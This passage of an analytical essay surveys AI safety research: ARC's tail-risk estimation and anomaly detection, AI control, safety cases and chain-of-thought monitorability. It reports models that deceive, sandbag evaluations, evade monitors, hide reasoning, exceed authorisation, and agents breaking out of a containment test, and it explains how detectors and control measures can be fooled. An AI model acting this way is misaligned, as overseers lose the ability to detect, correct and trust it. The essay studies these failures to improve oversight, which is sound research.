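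The timing of a tool's warning also matters. The probes on quirky models read the activations while Bob's name was in the prompt, and the probes on sleeper agents worked because the trigger was present. If a model were waiting for the factors of RSA-2048, such a probe might raise an alarm on the day the factors appeared. That would be valuable if someone could stop the model in time, but it wouldn't tell developers before release that the model was waiting. A few newer results come closer to the advance knowledge that Hubinger had asked for. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" on an arithmetic question unrelated to the objective. In *AuditBench*, when the model that favoured Anthropic researchers had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then asked questions as employees of different AI companies and found the favouritism in 29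 of 32 attempts, although it had started with no indication that a user's employer mattered. In both cases the tool exposed a trace of what the model had learned, which the auditor could follow without first producing the trigger.

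## Estimating the probability of catastrophe from a model's internals

An audit that finds nothing wrong with a model gives little evidence about failures it didn't test for. To quantify such failures, ARC, the organisation behind ELK, later tried to calculate from a model's internals how often the model would cause a catastrophe, without first finding an input that makes it do so. This revived the worst-case target in nearly its original form.

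### Alignment robustness

A 2024 overview divides most of ARC's research between two problems, ELK and alignment robustness. A system's alignment is robust if the system keeps trying to do what its operators want when it meets inputs unlike those in its training. The standard example of a failure is a deceptive model.

The overview traces the idea to Christiano's concept of malign failures. Like acceptability, alignment robustness doesn't require a model to do what is best or to avoid honest mistakes. The main difference is that acceptability is a standard for behaviour, while alignment robustness is about what a model is trying to do, which nobody can observe directly.

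ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) returns to judging a model by its behaviour. It assumes a catastrophe detector, a procedure that examines an output and decides whether it is catastrophic. The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching everything people would consider a catastrophe, and it must be possible to find a useful model that almost never sets it off. These requirements are nearly the same as Christiano's two conditions for acceptability, which are that the standard be strong enough to rely on and weak enough not to make training much harder.

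### Low probability estimation

With the detector assumed, the remaining task is low probability estimation. Let M be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C the detector, which gives 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate

Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D,

when the event is too rare to appear in tests. After 10,000 clean test runs, the true probability could be one in a million or one in a trillion, and the record would probably look the same.

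In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Jacob Hilton (2025) says that such small probabilities matter mainly because a rare failure can become much more common when the inputs change. ARC also expects a deceptive model to have a much higher probability of catastrophe than a benign one, so a rough estimate could tell the two apart even if both probabilities are far too small to observe. However good a deceptive model is at recognising tests, it will occasionally mistake a test for the real thing. A benign model almost never takes a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated.

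Developers would use the estimate in adversarial training. The adversary would propose a distribution of inputs instead of a single input, and training would lower the estimated probability of catastrophe on that distribution. ARC expects its methods to serve as the kind of relaxation that relaxed adversarial training needs. They would fill the role of the amplified overseer in Hubinger's 2019 penalty.

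Hilton's example is a model that misbehaves once the year is 2032, much like Hubinger's model that waits for a certain date. With low probability estimation, the adversary doesn't have to write a convincing newspaper from 2032. It can fill in the president's name and other details at random, and some of the resulting newspapers might pass as real, even if nobody knows which. If three neurons each check one detail, the estimator could detect that the model would misbehave if all three fired together. Training could then remove the behaviour without anyone producing a convincing newspaper.

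### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, which reviews its work in 2025, uses a simple calculation to show how knowledge of structure can help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. For a model that pays a firm's bills, the conditions might be that a payment is very large, goes to an unknown account and leaves no record. Suppose also that the conditions are independent and that each holds on one input in a million.

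The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Waiting for all three conditions to occur together would take about 10¹⁸ samples, or more than 30 years at a billion samples a second. Someone who knows the structure can instead estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which ARC says takes roughly three million samples. That figure is a little optimistic, because a million samples will miss a one-in-a-million event more than a third of the time. But even ten times as many samples, or 30 million, would be far fewer than 10¹⁸.

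The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single decision inside the model brings about all three, they always occur together, and the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC gives a small example of the same mistake. A circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so treating the halves as independent gives 1/16. But both halves use x₂, so only three inputs have to be 1, and the correct probability is 1/8.

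In a deceptive model, the shared cause would be the plan to misbehave. Knowing which small probabilities can be multiplied requires finding that plan or ruling it out, so the calculation needs transparency first.

### An explanation that nobody has to read

ARC imagines a formal explanation of a large network that an algorithm would use to calculate the estimate. The explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, because ARC doesn't expect people to understand the network's structure. No human has to follow the model's reasoning, which removes one of the oldest difficulties. But the explanation has to cover everything relevant to the estimate, whereas most interpretability researchers accept a partial picture that people can understand.

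To judge whether its methods are good enough, ARC compares them with sampling. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that anything one can estimate by running a network on random inputs, one can estimate at least as well by analysing its structure, with about the same amount of computation. Let M now stand for the network and the detector together, E[M] for its true average output and Var[M] for the variance of that output. The average of 1/ε² random runs has an expected squared error of ε²Var[M]. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, at most proportional to it in length, that allows an estimator G to achieve

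(G − E[M])² ≤ ε² Var[M]

in about the time those runs would take. If ε is 0.01, for example, G has to do as well as 10,000 runs. ARC hopes that an estimator that always matches sampling would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain so much structure.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and so about a million possible combinations, and a first analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 combinations and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for those 100 combinations, which puts the average at 100 in 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until given an argument that the other combinations behave the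 same way. Refusing to generalise like this would be unreasonable for most purposes, but it makes sense for a model that may be behaving well because someone is testing it.

The principle as stated has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version also requires that developers can find the explanation. A second process would run alongside training and build up the explanation as training builds up the network, using a similar amount of compute. That would roughly double the compute needed for training, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

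### The plan in 2026

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC describes the current plan, speaking only for himself. Developers would detect structure as training adds it to a model and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. They would then estimate the probability of catastrophe on a relevant distribution of inputs and train the model to reduce that probability.

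The plan now depends on watching the training process. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a finished model were scrambled this way, analysing it would be hopeless. Hubinger reached a similar conclusion in 2019 for a different reason. He argued that it is too late to inspect a model once it is trying to fool the inspectors.

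Winer lists five ingredients: estimators, tools that find structure, a way to handle real-world data, a definition of what to align the model to, and, optionally, a method for detecting anomalies. Most of the results so far concern the estimators. He admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

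### Results on real networks

ARC has published only small tests on trained language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used transformers, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, with one to four layers. The event that stood in for a catastrophe was the model's top prediction for the next word being one particular word, such as "tree". Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and had to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers ran the models about a billion times to find the correct probabilities.

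The best method based on internals splits the activations from each run into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs provide ten billion combinations. The method performed better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the event and then corrects for that bias. This comparison is less informative about transparency than it seems, because the method used only the final layer, and importance sampling used gradients, which also come from the model's internals.

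Other researchers have continued with methods closer to sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies the probabilities of each step given the one before. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. The steps don't have to be independent, but the method needs inputs that come gradually closer to the event. A model that fails catastrophically only when given the factors of RSA-2048 may offer no such steps, since a nearly correct factor is no more likely to trigger the failure than any other wrong number.

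ARC itself went back to simpler networks, and its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports its clearest success, on multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. The method takes a statistical description of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how it changes after each layer, without ever running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy.

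The advantage was even larger for rare events. With the computation needed for N samples, the method sometimes estimated to within 30% probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N, which are so small that sampling is practically useless. ARC also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, although ordinary training still worked better.

These networks have learned nothing, so they have no plans and very little structure. The method relies on the weights being random and would have to track other statistics in a trained network. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, and ARC expects it to be much harder. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Hilton said the same year that ARC had not demonstrated the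 matching sampling principle for realistic transformers, and ARC has not published such a demonstration since.

### Acceptable for the usual reasons

A detector that looks only at outputs can be fooled, just as the SmartVault's camera can. To address this, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output arose for the usual reasons. In training, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If it later shows one because of a picture in front of the lens, the explanation from training no longer fits, and the system raises an alarm. Developers could then train a model to avoid catastrophes that the detector catches, as well as outputs that look harmless but have an unusual cause.

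Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to describe how the method would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it studies why models perform well.

### The missing detector

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until early 2025, has written the most detailed criticism of its plans, and ARC recommends it to readers of its blog. One of his complaints is how much the plans assume. The detector is supposed to be slow but reliable, and he doubts that having one would help much with the remaining problem of finding the parts of the model that matter for catastrophe.

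ARC agrees that it doesn't know how to build the detector, but its best answer is that the detector can be weak. Even a robber who is very good at tampering with cameras might make a detectable mistake one time in a trillion. If developers can estimate that probability and use training to reduce it further, they might get a vault that defends its cameras without ever having encountered a sophisticated attack.

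This is a clever use of small probabilities, but it has the familiar problem that training to lower the chance of detectable tampering could produce either a vault that doesn't tamper or one that tampers without making mistakes. In an online discussion of the approach, one participant asked whether the detector would have to withstand this kind of training. Another agreed that it would have to be reasonably robust, but thought that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC relied on anomaly detection to cover the cases where a model fools the detector. Winer lists anomaly detection as optional, and it has made the least progress of the ingredients on the list, so for now nothing covers those cases.

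Hilton concedes that even a complete solution to low probability estimation would leave open how to define the catastrophe. He regards estimation as a hard core of the problem that can be studied by itself because it is purely formal. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and it gives ARC a clear numerical measure of progress, which ELK lacked. But C now depends on both the definition of "unacceptable" and the competence of whoever applies it, and the mathematics takes C as given. Winer calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

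### Harmless surprises and consistent deceivers

Matolcsi also doubts that anomaly detection could separate dangerous surprises from harmless ones. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. Nothing like this happened in training, so the camera shows the diamond for a highly unusual reason, even though the AI has done its job. Others at ARC agreed that such events would cause false alarms but expected this only from outlandish ones, while Matolcsi feared that even a new kind of drill would cause one.

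ARC suggests exploiting the fragility of tampering. If an AI carries out only half of an honest plan to defend the diamond, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will all show the same thing. If it carries out half of a plan to fool two cameras, one may show the diamond and the other an empty room. A system could therefore remove parts of a plan and check whether the predicted pictures still match. Matolcsi liked the idea but found a case where it fails. If the robber is trying to fool the cameras and the AI is protecting them, carrying out half of the AI's honest plan leaves some cameras unprotected, and the pictures again don't match.

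A model that was deceptive throughout training is an even harder case. It behaved well in training because that served its long-term aims, and it would betray its developers for the same reason, so in one sense the betrayal isn't unusual. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" would flag the betrayal but also many harmless novelties, while a broad one would flag neither. Matolcsi accepts that a good definition might exist in between, but never understood why ARC was confident that one does.

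Watching training from the start could help here. Winer expects that whenever a model learns a fact, the estimator's advice would incorporate it, so an evil plan that relied on the fact would show up in the estimated probability of catastrophe. This would catch a model that deceives consistently, without needing a definition of an anomaly. The method would still need a detector that recognises the harm, and nobody has yet built such advice for a trained language model.

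### How much the estimator has to know

Even a perfect estimator has trouble with RSA-2048. If a distribution fills in random numbers, the chance of getting the right factors is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, which is too small to have much effect on training. Hilton suggests that the adversary could describe a distribution indirectly, for example as all the inputs that satisfy some condition, without being able to produce any of them. This is the same idea as Christiano's pseudo-input. ARC acknowledges that it needs such distributions, but according to Matolcsi it had no concrete proposal for handling them.

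He also asks how anyone could estimate the chance that a chatbot, given ten random words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story can reach that ending in countless unlikely ways. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds.

ARC's usual reply is that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's knowledge, because a model that can't tell that a situation calls for betrayal can't plan for that situation. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what "the model's knowledge" means here, without success. If it means a probability that the model explicitly considers when it plans, then extracting that probability from an unwilling model is an instance of ELK. ARC's two problems would then share a central difficulty, which a better method for adding up rare events wouldn't remove.

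Real data poses a different problem. A model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but no analysis of its structure will explain why, because the reason is a fact about the world. Winer would let the estimator learn such facts from ordinary samples. He argues that nothing has shaped the world to fool people, as training may have shaped a model, though he makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. A mathematician later objected that a growing share of training data comes from other models, so the data may also have been shaped to fool people. The mathematician admired ARC's mathematics but didn't expect it to produce a guarantee for the most advanced systems within the next few years.

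### The odds

Matolcsi puts the chance that the whole plan succeeds close to zero, and reports that ARC's researchers usually say 10% to 20% for its most ambitious version.

In *returning to arc*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the plan about a 10% chance. He thinks it rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one in the end. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so that developers who can train a network can also explain it. He gives this less than even odds. He still considers ARC's approach the best single backup in case existing methods fail. He puts the chance of their failing before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20% to 30%. If ARC's approach doesn't work, he sees a significant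 chance that this will become clear within six to twelve months.

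## AI control and assurance that does not depend on the model's motives

ARC's plan needs an estimator that accounts for everything a model might do. AI control avoids that need. Developers try to show that a particular deployment would stay safe even if the model had a hidden tendency to cause a catastrophe, so they don't have to show that it has no such tendency.

A firm can treat its bookkeeper the same way. It may never learn whether she would steal, but it can stop her from making large payments alone and check the accounts often enough to limit what she could take. If these measures work well, the firm doesn't have to guess what would tempt her to steal.

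AI control changes what "worst case" means. Christiano and Hubinger asked how a given model would behave on any input, whereas control researchers ask what would happen in a given deployment if the model had the worst possible motives. The developers don't have to know that a model would misbehave on seeing the factors of RSA-2048, but they do have to limit the harm it could do if it saw them.

### An argument about a deployment

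Developers can set out such a claim in a safety case, a document that several safety-critical industries already use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Context matters because a model that drafts letters for a clerk to read has fewer ways to do harm than the same model with access to a bank account. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". Both definitions still depend on what counts as acceptable, which Christiano left undefined, but they apply that standard to a whole system in its setting.

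*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes how safety arguments may have to change as models improve. The developer of a weak model can argue inability, meaning that the model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. Once a model could do serious harm, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it, which is control. If the safeguards might fail, the developer has to argue that the model is trustworthy and wouldn't do serious harm even though it could. Control therefore suits models that are capable enough to be dangerous but not to defeat the safeguards around them.

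### Generalising without room for mistakes

*Giving AIs safe motivations*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes the problem of generalisation without room for mistakes, which developers face when they rely on a model's trustworthiness. They have to train and test the model on safe inputs and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, where they might not get a second try.

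Carlsmith doesn't think it is hopeless to get a model to behave well on untested dangerous inputs. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance, and engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. He also points out that a model needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one.

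But several problems make the leap harder. Most are familiar from relaxed adversarial training and ELK, such as inputs that nobody can produce and reasoning that nobody can see. Developers may also recognise bad behaviour in safe tests but fail to train it away. A developer who relies on a model's motives faces all of these problems at once.

Safe tests also become scarcer as models improve. Developers can test a model that is bad at hacking on an ordinary computer network, but the same test may be dangerous with a model that is very good at it. Carlsmith adds that this happens unless developers' control over the model's options improves at a comparable rate. Restricting a model's options prevents some harm directly and also lets developers safely study its motives in more situations, so even someone who expects to rely on good motives in the end has a reason to want control.

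### How Redwood came to control

Redwood Research, which built the injury classifier, published its first paper on AI control in December 2023. Its researchers call for safeguards that would prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if a model were misaligned and tried to get around them. Their main argument is that developers can test whether a model can defeat a set of safeguards, much as they test its other abilities, but nobody has a reliable test for a model's motives.

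Redwood worked on adversarial training and interpretability before it worked on control. In its accounts of that earlier work, it doesn't say that it gave up on both because the hard part of the problem kept reappearing somewhere else. In his 2022 retrospective, Ziegler mostly blamed the team's own choices. Redwood was still testing techniques that read a model's internals in its 2023 benchmarks for measurement tampering, which Ryan Greenblatt helped to write before he became one of the main advocates of control.

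The criticism that narrower targets only moved the difficulty therefore parallels Redwood's change of approach, but these accounts don't show that it caused the change. It may have had some influence, given Christiano's ties to Redwood. However, the classifier's honest mistakes gave Redwood a reason to doubt that adversarial training could reach "never", but provided no direct evidence about transparency.

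### Making the stakes low

The debate-based safety case sketch relaxes the worst-case demand in another way. It proposes that developers choose a deployment that is low-stakes in Christiano's sense, then argue that training makes the model honest enough for it. The argument still depends partly on how the model tends to behave, so this isn't control in the full sense.

The model in the sketch is a research agent inside an AI company, and it might sabotage research, for example by reporting false results. It works offline for perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take a person one to two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset its environment, which limits how many actions it can coordinate. They avoid giving it questions that involve value judgements, and they keep retraining it on its work.

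The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debating models close to their best possible play.
2. Models that play this well make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued retraining keeps this fraction small during deployment.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome while making that many mistakes.

The last claim replaces the demand that the model never fail. Suppose the agent writes 500 reports a year and at most 1% of them, or five, are dishonest. The developer can tolerate that if each one wastes only a few weeks of work. But suppose the developer uses one of the 500 to decide whether the next model is safe to release. A model that makes random mistakes has at most a 1% chance of getting that report wrong, but a model that lies on purpose could choose to lie in that report. The developer therefore has to show that even the five most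 harmful lies would be tolerable, which is much harder than counting the lies.

According to the sketch, nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and nobody knows how to guarantee that the models aren't holding back during training. The argument also assumes that people's judgements in the debates are reliable enough, that the environment is secure, and that the model isn't extremely superhuman.

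The assumption about security now looks weaker than it did in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI concludes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone to contain highly capable models, and it now believes developers should train them with no live internet access. The incident doesn't refute the sketch, which had already specified an offline data centre, but it does show that a developer can misjudge which environments are low-stakes.

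### What counts as harm

Control doesn't require proof that a model has good motives, but developers still have to say what the safeguards must prevent. This is easier in one respect than defining acceptable behaviour. It doesn't matter whether the model would cause the outcome deliberately or by accident, so developers don't have to draw Christiano's blurry line between malign and benign failures. Carlsmith also expects the most familiar kinds of rogue behaviour, such as sabotage or an attempt to take over the world, to violate almost any reasonable instructions, although he allows that a few cases are philosophically subtle.

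Developers have begun to write such standards down. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last criterion is close to what Christiano meant by high stakes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its terms for catastrophic and systemic risk from Californian and EU law. None of this existed in 2018, and it is progress on a question that the early proposals left for someone else to answer.

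These standards work best for sudden, measurable events. The 2025 framework leaves persuasion to OpenAI's other policies, and the sabotage in the debate sketch would be hard to fit into that framework. A subtly flawed experiment may look the same whether the model was careless or dishonest, and the damage may appear only when someone builds on the result years later. Treating every flawed experiment as a catastrophe would make the model useless, so the developers would need some idea of how many flaws, and which ones, they can tolerate.

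### Who can judge the work

Control also requires someone to notice when a model does something harmful. A control overseer can manage with less knowledge than Hubinger's overseer, because she only has to recognise harmful actions, not know everything behind them. She can refuse work she can't follow, but this gives up much of the model's usefulness if it was meant to do work that people can't easily do.

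An investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how far competent people can fall short. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, or left out key details. He also said he lacked good ways to oversee what many AI agents working together are doing and aiming at.

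This comes from someone who has argued for control for years and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems. The investigators also knew from the start that something had gone wrong, an advantage that an overseer in a live deployment would lack. But six days is a short time, and a company that monitors its own models can prepare its tools in advance.

Better tools would still leave the problem that ARC described with the SmartVault. If a harmful action looks harmless on every screen the overseer has, looking only for actions doesn't help her. Limiting what the model can do may reduce such cases, but the developers can't know that none remain unless they know what the model is capable of.

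### How capable is the model?

Safeguards that contain one model may not contain a more capable one, so developers need an upper bound on the model's abilities. Tests don't naturally provide one. Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may not have tried. This ambiguity matters most for control, which is meant to work even if the model deliberately performs below its ability.

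So motives, which control set aside, matter again when someone measures a model's ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. They had instructed it to do this, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would do so otherwise. But a developer who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on motives can't assume that a low score from such a model reflects low ability.

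Developers can allow for this by assuming that a model is more capable than it appears and leaving a wide margin. This works if they know roughly how wrong their estimate could be, which they are least likely to know for new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work for long periods on open-ended problems. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Retraining and repair were possible because these failures were recoverable, but developers can't assume that about the failures control is meant to prevent.

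### A smaller problem for a limited time

Critics can fairly say that AI control moves the difficulty again, from proving that a model's motives are good to defining harm, finding an overseer who can recognise it and making a trustworthy estimate of the model's abilities. The last two tasks require much the same understanding of the model that the earlier proposals lacked.

Redwood's researchers reply that they meant control to work only for early models, which would be capable enough to transform research but not vastly more capable than people. If developers can use such models safely for a few years, the models might do much of the work needed to align their successors. Carlsmith similarly hopes that once developers have made a powerful AI safe, it could help them with each later, more dangerous step.

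I think this reply succeeds for the models it covers. A moderately capable model leaves a smaller problem, because people can judge much of what it does and can be fairly confident about what it can't do. The developers don't need to find every trigger or translate every concept the model uses. But each of these advantages shrinks as models improve, so control mostly postpones the original problem. The value of the delay depends partly on whether people can tell good alignment research from bad when a model produces it. A misaligned model would have strong reason to get that research wrong, which is the case the debate sketch tries to handle.

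Nobody knows how long the period will last. OpenAI's overview says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Developers can therefore no longer argue that their models lack the relevant skills, although the overview doesn't show that Astra could defeat well-designed safeguards.

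One way to prolong the period is to stop models from improving too fast. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes evolving limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. It warns that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. To measure capability, it suggests using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity may be a good measure of general ability, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model could get past a particular safeguard.

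### Monitorability in 2026

Much of today's oversight depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The chain of thought is an easy form of transparency because overseers can read it in ordinary language instead of decoding the model's activations, but a model can leave important reasoning out of it.

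OpenAI has relied on monitoring models' reasoning for some of its more encouraging results. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a training method reduced covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in one model. The company cautioned that the result depended on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning. Gizmodo noted that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a paper that year that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

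Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and stressed that most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told it to avoid detection. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its new architecture, which other companies might develop further until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

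By OpenAI's measures, Astra was also better aligned. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so the drop may partly reflect misbehaviour that went undetected. OpenAI has other evidence for the improvement, including tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope. It concludes that researchers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

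The same document calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. A control argument would reverse that order, because it has to hold even if alignment fails. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it depends more on isolation and monitoring. When a model gains wider access, alignment becomes more important. This is a sensible way to combine imperfect defences, but it means the company depends more on a model's motives just as the model gets more opportunities to do harm.

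Developers also still use alignment tests to decide which models to release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Researchers could see these failures, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In one of the company's studies, models that often reasoned about what was expected of them in an evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Tests can therefore understate or overstate how well a model behaves in real use, though models that did better in one still tended to do better in the other.

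OpenAI has started to collect this evidence into safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can usually rely on the next aircraft obeying the same physics as the last one.

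The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal or external deployment. They combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. One guideline is that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. Christiano feared a similar outcome in 2018.

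Outside assessors will check some of the claims. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether the models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first three questions concern what the models have learned to do or have already done. Only the last is close to a control claim, and even if the reasoning were detectable, that wouldn't establish that anyone could stop the model in time.

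In its November proposal, OpenAI argues that because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, the criteria for going beyond the first shared capability threshold should focus on monitorability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on an essay by Pachocki, who wants developers to agree in advance on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold. Under such a rule, developers whose model passed every alignment test would still have to wait until they could monitor it well enough.
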